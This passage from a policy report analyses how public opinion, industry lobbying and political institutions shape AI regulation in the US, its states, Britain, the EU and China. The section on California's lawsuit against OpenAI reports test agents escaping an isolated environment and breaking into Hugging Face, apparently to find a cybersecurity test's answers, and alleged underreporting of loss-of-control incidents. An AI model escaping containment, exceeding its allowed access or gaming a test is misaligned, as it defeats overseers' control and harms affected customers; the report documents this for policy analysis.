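Trump's record on chips fits less well with the goal of staying ahead of China. In December 2025 he approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which a president concerned mainly with keeping a lead would probably have blocked. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, the policy helps Nvidia at least as much as it helps the United States stay ahead.

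Congress grew more willing to act in September but did not pass a law. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). By then, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026)). But only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs could plausibly pass before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

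Warnings from inside the industry may have influenced some legislators more than their voters did. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked for a special Senate committee on AI after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of a race to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallup's surveys showed no rise in AI's importance to the public over those weeks, so growing concern among voters is unlikely to explain the senators' requests.

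### Divisions within the parties

Republicans disagree about whether the industry needs binding rules. Trump and Cruz want few, and Johnson would accept some oversight. Hawley wants the government to monitor dangerous models, while Blackburn and many governors have defended state laws. This split helped prevent party leaders from passing preemption in 2025. But too few Republicans have favored regulation to pass a law that Trump opposes.

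Democrats united against the 2025 moratorium without having to choose between a narrow safety law and a halt to the industry, and they do not agree on what should replace it. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a commission on "AI and the Innovation Economy," a name that reflects a wish to promote AI as well as restrain it (Route Fifty, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, 2025). A year later Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models, building data centers and selling AI chips to China. She complained that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

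Some voters who want regulation have noticed that Democrats have no common plan. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah frustrated by Trump's opposition to rules, told Ortutay and Sanders before the midterms that she did not think Democrats would do better.

### What the new Congress plans to do

Within days of the election, Democrats promised bills to protect consumers from data centers' electricity costs, require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, named energy costs as a priority. Trahan planned to pursue testing and liability, and Zoe Lofgren of California promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills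 When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)).

AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer, and on November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he mentioned young people's careers, families' energy bills, farmers' water and experts' warnings of catastrophe. He suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He also called the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election and argued that a special committee would position Democrats as "the party Americans trust."

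This is unusually direct evidence that a senator saw AI as a way to win votes, and it fits the theory of issue ownership. That motive could make compromise harder, because neither party can campaign much on a law that both support.

Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers, tighter export controls and a joint congressional committee, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The party had kept its existing leaders by early December, wrote Beeton (2026), in *Elections Have Consequences*. Some advocates of regulation were worried by Schumer's record, including Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who criticized him in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* for doing much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors when he was majority leader in 2023. Those meetings produced no broad AI law, even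 though the president was a Democrat.

Vote counts in Congress limit what any leader can do. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Trump has also rejected calls for mandatory rules. The table uses the 259 House seats that Beeton reported with three races undecided, and Hickenlooper's estimate of up to 56 Senate seats. It assumes that every member votes and all Democrats vote the same way.

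| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | Up to 56 | At least 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | Up to 56 | At least 11 |

Winning the three undecided races would cut the number of House Republicans needed for an override to 28. The FRONTIER Act, a compromise with a Republican, began with three Republican sponsors.

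Democrats could avoid a filibuster through reconciliation, as they plan to do for health care. But the Byrd Rule would apply to them too, so they could more easily tax AI companies or attach conditions to grants than require safety tests. Ed Mills, who follows policy for the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats might instead put AI rules into a must-pass bill. Republicans failed with that tactic in 2025, but vetoing a defense bill over popular safety rules would hurt Trump politically. Mills also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

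Investigations face fewer obstacles, because a committee can demand documents and testimony without Trump's approval. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to a tracker by Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Such inquiries could uncover internal documents that show whether executives made their voluntary pledges to head off legislation.

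Investors seem to have taken the prospect of new rules seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. But investors also feared that the industry's huge spending would not pay off, so the size of the fall does not show how much regulation they expected.

### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

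American lawmaking favors existing rules, so in July 2025 four Republican senators were enough to save state AI laws. A mandatory testing law would need a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Public support for regulation can therefore be strong enough to stop a bill the industry wants but too weak to pass one it dislikes.

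Several Republicans defected even though the moratorium needed only a simple majority, belonged to a bill their party badly wanted to pass, and had the support of the White House and the largest companies. Procedure alone therefore does not explain its defeat. The governors' demands are the best-documented cause of the defections, and fear of having to defend the clause to voters is a plausible additional one.

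Public opinion has done less to produce new laws, partly because only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Trump therefore risks little with his own voters by resisting a slowdown. Few people in either party choose a candidate because of AI. People who want regulation also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws, which gives legislators who prefer to delay a respectable reason to do so.

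Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove the images. The victims were easy to identify, almost no one in Congress opposed the bill, and Meta and other large platforms supported it. The public also supports mandatory testing of AI models, but the benefits of testing are harder to see and some companies would have to delay products.

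Some legislators doubt that Congress can act before the harm is serious. Dave Min, a Democrat from California, feared "a revolution on our hands" once people in his colleagues' districts began to feel AI's effects. Maxwell Frost of Florida said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place, according to Min's office. The best measure of voters' influence in 2027 will be how Republicans from competitive districts vote on mandatory testing.

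## State AI laws and lawsuits

States have kept making AI rules while Congress has not. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite Trump's executive order, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and by June the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threats to sue states or withhold money. States also provide better evidence than Congress of how public pressure affects legislation, because similar bills have passed in some states and failed in others. Polls find majority support for AI rules almost everywhere, so popularity alone can't explain why only some of these bills passed.

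### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to stop advanced AI models from causing disasters such as major cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The bill also made Nancy Pelosi and other leading California politicians nervous about offending the industry, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

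Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but argued that a law covering only large, expensive models would create a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California (California Governor's Office, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). That concentration gives the industry what Culpepper calls structural power. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto, saying the bill would have put California's place as the center of AI at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

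Newsom also set up a group of experts, which recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained both, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The main differences below come from the veto message, the Los Angeles Times, Gluck, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Edwards's *California's newly signed AI law* (2025).

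| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Required | Not required, but companies must publish their safety protocols |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Enforcement | Liability for "critical harms" | Weaker |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Companies report serious safety incidents to the state |
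| Companies covered | Developers of large models and firms that supply the computing power | Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish protocols |

Support for the bill changed along with its text. Newsom had gone from blocking Wiener to negotiating with him, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Several large technology companies were asking Congress that same summer to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all, so the headline of Edwards's article overstates the case when it says the law gave such companies exactly what they wanted. After the Senate refused, a light state law that other states might copy was probably the best result they could expect. The lack of federal rules also gave Newsom a reason to sign, since he could present SB 53 as a national model.

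Some evidence suggests that public opinion mattered. Newsom promised to work on another bill when he vetoed the first, and the California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law would help build public trust. But opinion did not change enough to explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the next. Pew's national measure of concern about AI barely moved between August 2024 and June 2025. The text changed far more between the two bills, in the direction the industry preferred. Public concern may explain why California passed a safety law, but not why the law requires disclosure instead of testing.

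### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew millions of dollars from AI super PACs. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. New York governors have the unusual ability to negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed. Legislators agree to adopt these "chapter amendments" later in return for the governor's signature, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

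Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her draft would have cut the maximum penalties from between $10 million and $30 million to $1 million, and given companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). The sponsors refused to weaken the bill that much, and City & State (2025) described an initial stalemate.

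Hochul and the bill's sponsors reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new state office to receive companies' reports. Hochul got lower penalties and much of California's wording. The state senate approved the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that she signed them in March 2026 and that the resulting law closely tracks California's SB 53.

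Hochul's draft is strong evidence of industry influence. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists had argued for uniform state rules so that companies know what to expect. The draft gave them almost exactly that. Some groups that wanted the changes had held fundraisers for her. The donations may not have changed her position, since a governor could sincerely prefer one standard, especially with the White House threatening to sue states. But there is no sign that voters asked for longer deadlines or smaller fines.

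Public opinion may still have helped the bill survive. Hochul could have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but national polls offered little evidence that voters would welcome a veto. However, the argument over the bill's contents took place in private after the legislature had voted, and few voters probably followed a dispute about reporting deadlines. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do best in such conditions.

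In 2026 the Illinois legislature went beyond the industry's preferred text, passing a bill that built on the California and New York laws and also required independent audits. The bill had nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans. Bores had said that the RAISE Act "raised the floor" for AI safety laws, and the Illinois bill is some evidence that he was right. A weak law in one state can make a stronger one easier to pass in another, because legislators need to defend only the addition.

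### Chatbots and children

Laws on chatbots and children have spread much faster. By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, humanlike conversations with users (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Four of the twelve states (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) are Republican-led. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in 2025, was a model for many of the other laws. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, to have a plan for users in a mental health crisis, and to block sexual content for minors (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

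Nebraska's legislature passed its version by 49 votes to 0 in April 2026. Representatives of Google and the state chamber of commerce's technology group spoke in favor at the hearing and nobody spoke against, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*. Still, a month before the vote the bill seemed likely to die in committee. Legislators saved it by attaching it to a bill on agricultural data, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The chatbot law takes effect in July 2027.

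Chatbot harm to children is easier to legislate on partly because the victims are easy to identify, as with the federal Take It Down Act, and their parents can speak for them. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado approached her state's lawmakers after her 13-year-old daughter, who had been using chatbots made by Character.AI, died by suicide. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes her case and counts at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Few politicians want to argue against such parents. Advocates of safety testing have no comparable witnesses, because no rogue superintelligence has yet killed anyone.

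Trump's order also exempted child safety, which let Republican legislators act without openly defying him. The laws require fairly little of companies. Reminding users that a chatbot is not human, for example, costs much less than delaying a new model.

Companies have also helped write the rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six similar bills from early 2026 and found that five, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots that are part of another service. That exemption could cover products from Meta and Google. Some bills let only the state attorney general enforce them, so families could not sue under them. Several applied extra protections only when a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor. Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that companies cannot verify a user's age without invading privacy. This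 problem is real, but it does not justify exempting a chatbot for being part of a larger app.

Public concern is a likely cause of these laws, since they passed in states with very different politics and address harms that parents and journalists had publicized. But a unanimous vote is weak evidence that voters overcame industry opposition when the best-known company at the hearing supported the bill. Stricter bills are a better test of voters' influence. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* reports that Newsom vetoed one of them, AB 1064, in the same year he signed SB 243. Industry support does not guarantee success either, since Arizona's governor vetoed a bill that Google backed and both chambers had passed.

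### A popular bill that failed in Utah

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments and child protection plans and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set fines of up to $3 million. In a January 2026 poll, more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of it, according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026).

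On February 12 the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable". The only reason it gave was that the bill conflicted with the administration's AI agenda. According to KUER (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns, but the sponsor did not explain them when asked. The Republican majority leader in the House then had the bill set aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026).

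The 90% figure probably overstates how much Utahns wanted this law, since people tend to approve of safety measures when a pollster describes them one at a time. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) found that 63% of the state's Republicans and 68% of its Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. The Sutherland Institute, a Utah research group, found that 80% thought parents were mainly responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, while 3% named the state government, but that 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids," and support for those other parts may well have been weaker. But none of these polls suggests that voters wanted the bill to fail.

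The White House also intervened in other Republican states. Florida's Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the House speaker refused to take it up, saying he shared the White House's view (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to complain about the pressure. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager told a committee that he had cut parts of his bill at the White House's suggestion, after a phone call that morning. The bill no longer covered companies just because they developed frontier models. It covered "only chatbots," he said (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Nebraska legislators narrowed a similar bill in the same way.

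Utah's leaders likewise supported another Fiefia bill, on chatbots and minors, while HB 286 died. Trump's opposition to HB 286 can explain why they treated the two bills differently, but public opinion cannot, because the public favored both. A Republican legislator who angers the White House may face a primary challenge, while few voters will punish him for dropping a transparency bill. California and New York passed laws on advanced models under Democratic governors who had less to fear from Trump, but even there the industry strongly influenced the final text.

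### Attorneys general

A state's attorney general can sue a company under existing consumer protection law without waiting for the legislature to act. In August 2025, 45 state and territorial attorneys general warned 12 AI companies about the risks their products posed to children, as Werner (2025) reported in *California AG to AI Industry*. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, eight more states filed suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. Some of the states also asked for limits on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built parental controls and other protections for young users.

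Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that seven of those eight states have Republican attorneys general. Republicans who could not easily pass a law against the White House's wishes could still sue an AI company. Either the midterms or Meta's settlement could explain the timing. The suits came less than three weeks before the midterms, when elected officials want voters' attention, and less than two months after the settlement showed that such cases can win money.

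California's suit against OpenAI concerns the safety of AI systems themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

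California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

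OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behavior (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' problems may help determine what counts as a reasonable safeguard, but they don't refute the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own problems.

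The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. The fines could be small. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta named two, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

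A court could count far more violations, for example one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Most importantly, he is asking for orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. If he wins them, California could have binding safeguards at one company, two years after Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required them across the industry.

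Bonta's attitude had hardened. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups pressed him to reopen the deal that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). That pressure may have made him more willing to sue, although it came from organized groups and was about a different complaint.

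The break-in is a simpler explanation. Bonta announced his investigation in September, after OpenAI published its account of the incident, and sued less than seven weeks after serving a subpoena. He filed the suit 13 days after the midterms, too late to win votes in them. An attorney general can therefore act on a serious incident even when few voters name AI as a priority, though widespread distrust of AI companies makes suing one politically safer.

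## Public opinion and regulation in other countries

Among the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU) and China, AI laws tend to be stricter where the public is less hostile to AI. Britons and Americans are warier of AI than most people in continental Europe, but their national governments have put fewer binding rules on AI companies than the EU has. China's public is among the most optimistic about AI in the world, and AI companies there work under extensive rules.

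### What the international surveys measured

The polling firm Ipsos asks people every year whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, in a separate question, whether they find them exciting. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 50% were nervous and about as many were excited. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Comparable figures on AI companies are harder to find. In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 47% were confident that companies using AI would protect their personal data, which is only one part of trust.

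The Pew Research Center also asks people outside the United States whether they are more concerned or excited about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's latest survey, which covered 37 countries between February and June. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited and 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In the United States, 52% were more concerned.

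Gallup published more positive results five days later. In 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reported high levels of worry in Western countries. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs.

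A country's rank can depend heavily on the question asked. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). A year later, roughly 70% or more of South Koreans expected AI to eliminate jobs, about the same share as in the United States.

Ipsos interviews people online. In poorer countries, people who answer online surveys tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Pew found that heavy internet users are more enthusiastic about AI, so Ipsos's figures probably exaggerate optimism in countries where many people are offline. Pew's nationally representative samples avoid this problem, but translation can still distort comparisons between countries in any survey. A word for "nervous" may suggest mild unease in one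 language and fear in another. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with whatever statement they are given in a survey.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Ipsos has changed the list of countries it surveys over time, so comparing averages from different years can also mislead. The average share who were nervous was 53% across 30 countries in 2025, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, and three points lower in 2026. Some of that fall may come from the countries Ipsos added.

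### Four places compared

English, Posthofen and colleagues used surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries for a YouGov research paper, most of them from September and December 2025. Respondents said whether it was more important for governments to put "effective regulations" in place, even if this slowed AI down, or for companies to develop AI freely. A majority in every country chose regulation. The word "effective" probably increased support for regulation, but respondents in every country saw similar wording, so the differences between countries are still informative.

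The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI's effects on society so far, and Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports the results. The table lists both surveys alongside the main rules.

| | AI's effects on society are already negative (Social Europe) | Regulation before free development (English and colleagues) | Main rules for AI companies |
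|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 46% | 78% | No general AI law; existing regulators and voluntary testing |
| United States | 50% | 71% | No federal testing law; some states require disclosure |
| European Union | 35% (continental Europe) | 73% in Spain, 59% in Germany, 55% in Romania | The AI Act, with some duties postponed |
| China | – | – | Security assessments, registration of algorithms, labels on AI content, censorship |

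Britain is the clearest example of public hostility not leading to binding rules for advanced AI. Only 8% of Britons preferred free development of AI. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. It had a large enough majority in Parliament to pass them, but it postponed the bill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but companies give it access voluntarily.

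China shows that a country can adopt strict AI rules without a hostile public. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Some may have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes, but Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which didn't require participants to criticize anything, also found almost no preference for safety over innovation in China. The government regulates chatbots because it wants to control what people read. Since August 2023, it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," and those that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment.

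The timing also suggests that public hostility did not prompt the European law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after chatbots had become famous, so public concern may have influenced those duties.

The laws could also have shaped opinion. In Wlezien's thermostatic model, public demand for a policy falls as governments supply it, so Europeans may be calmer because they already have a law. The British and American figures fit this idea, but Spain's do not. Spaniards and Romanians live under the same AI Act, yet support for regulation is much higher in Spain (73%) than in Romania (55%). Spaniards are also the most positive about AI of the publics that English and colleagues studied, so demand for rules may be a poor measure of hostility.

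Social Europe suggests simpler reasons why Europeans are less hostile to AI. Europe does not lead in building the most advanced models, and the job losses that people blame on AI have not begun there. Huge data centers have also provoked less local anger. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news, while the shares in European countries were between a third and a half of that. If this explanation is right, harms and visible construction affect opinion more than regulation does.

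### Europe delays its own law

On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the AI Act's most important duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The changes took effect on July 27. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the first formal amendments to the Act since the EU adopted it in June 2024.

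The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose models, have had separate duties since August 2025.

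In a Verian survey for the European Commission, 84% of respondents agreed that AI and robots need careful management, and 66% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, although 62% viewed its presence at work favorably (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). This support for careful management does not suggest that European voters wanted the 16-month delay.

The official reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The delay was also part of a much larger effort to simplify European laws. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists ten simplification packages, on subjects from farming to defense. EU leaders had called for simplification in general, so a change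 of mood about AI is unlikely to have caused the delay.

The same amendments made one rule stricter. From December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal in which users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, digitally undressed people in photographs. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the deal, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate," according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

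Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts this combination. Companies got relief on the compliance dates for high-risk software, which few voters follow. The law became tougher within months of the Grok scandal, which had obvious victims and a famous culprit. Because the same legislators passed both changes in one package, differences between countries cannot explain the contrast. However, this is only one package, and banning "nudification" apps has little effect on most AI companies.

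### Trust, political systems and foreign companies

Opinion about AI explains little of the difference between the four places. Trust in government may be another cause, since people who trust the state may accept more rules from it. In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI (Poushter, Corichi and Fagan, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025), compared with 44% of Americans (Futurism, *Désabusé et Méfiant*). A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

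These figures fit America's light rules and Europe's stricter ones, but people may trust the EU on AI because it already has a law. Trust also depends on who is in power. IT-Online reported that 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI in 2025, during Trump's presidency. The national figure would probably change with the next president, so it is a poor explanation for laws that take years to write. Trust doesn't explain the difference between Britain and Germany either. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Britons preferred government to company rule-making about as strongly as Germans did, but only Germany is covered by the AI Act.

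Political systems explain more, though in a different way in each place. A US bill can fail in either chamber, or be blocked by a filibuster or a veto. China's government faces no competitive elections. EU laws should be hard to pass, because both the Parliament and the member states must agree to them. But the Commission's main power is writing common rules for the European market, and it proposes them whether or not voters are asking for them. Britain has fewer obstacles to passing a law than the US or the EU, but still has no general AI law. The government's priorities, above all economic growth, matter more there than its procedures.

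Another possible cause is that the leading AI companies are foreign. A government gives up less by regulating another country's companies, as Hungary did with its taxes on foreign banks. The AI Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes, so many of its costs fall on American firms. The best evidence for this explanation is that in late 2023 France and Germany, which had promising AI companies in Mistral and Aleph Alpha, pressed with Italy for lighter rules on general-purpose models.

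This explanation fits the United States and the EU but not Britain or China. Britain depends on American AI companies and regulates them lightly, perhaps because it wants their investment. Nearly all the companies subject to China's strictest rules are Chinese.

### American companies and their leaders abroad

English and colleagues asked people outside the United States whether their authorities should enforce regulations on "Big Tech" even at the risk of annoying Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him.

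| | Enforce the rules | Ease off |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 75% | 9% |
| Australia | 74% | 11% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 10% |
| Canada | 66% | 15% |
| Spain | 65% | 18% |
| Germany | 64% | 11% |
| France | 53% | 17% |
| Italy | 53% | 15% |
| Romania | 43% | 29% |

These margins are large, but the question mixes opinions of technology companies with opinions of Trump, as the researchers acknowledge. *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (Razdan, 2026) reports that only 23% of people in a 36-country Pew survey had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026) found that ratings of the United States had also fallen. Someone with no opinion of Google might still want her government to stand up to Trump. A pollster could separate these opinions by asking half the sample the same question without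 his name.

There is much less evidence about the executives themselves. Lahiri wrote that distrust on both sides of the Atlantic extends to tech executives, but the only figures given for named executives come from the CNBC survey of young Americans. Hostility to Musk or Altman may be just as strong abroad, but no survey cited here measures it. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on daily tracking of brands in more than 40 countries, which could show whether people trust American AI products less than local ones, though trust in a brand may differ from trust in its chief executive.

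Some of the wariness may be about foreign control in general. In a poll by the research firm Public First, described by The Next Web, over 75% of people said it was important that their data stay in their own country. That concern applies to Chinese companies as much as to American ones. It is also a reason for rules on where companies store data, which would not make AI models safer.

### How much four cases can prove

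Four places are too few to show statistically whether public hostility is linked to stricter laws. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so even if the two were unrelated, ranking the places by hostility and by strictness would produce identical or exactly reversed orders about 8% of the time. Researchers usually accept no more than 5%. The ranking by strictness is also debatable, since China's rules are strict about speech and the EU's about uses such as hiring.

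Adding the EU's member states to the comparison would not help much, because they share one law. If countries from the rest of the world were added, wealth could make hostility and regulation rise together even if neither affected the other. People in wealthier countries have heard more about AI and are more likely to expect it to destroy jobs, according to Pew. Wealthy countries also have more officials who can write and enforce complicated rules.

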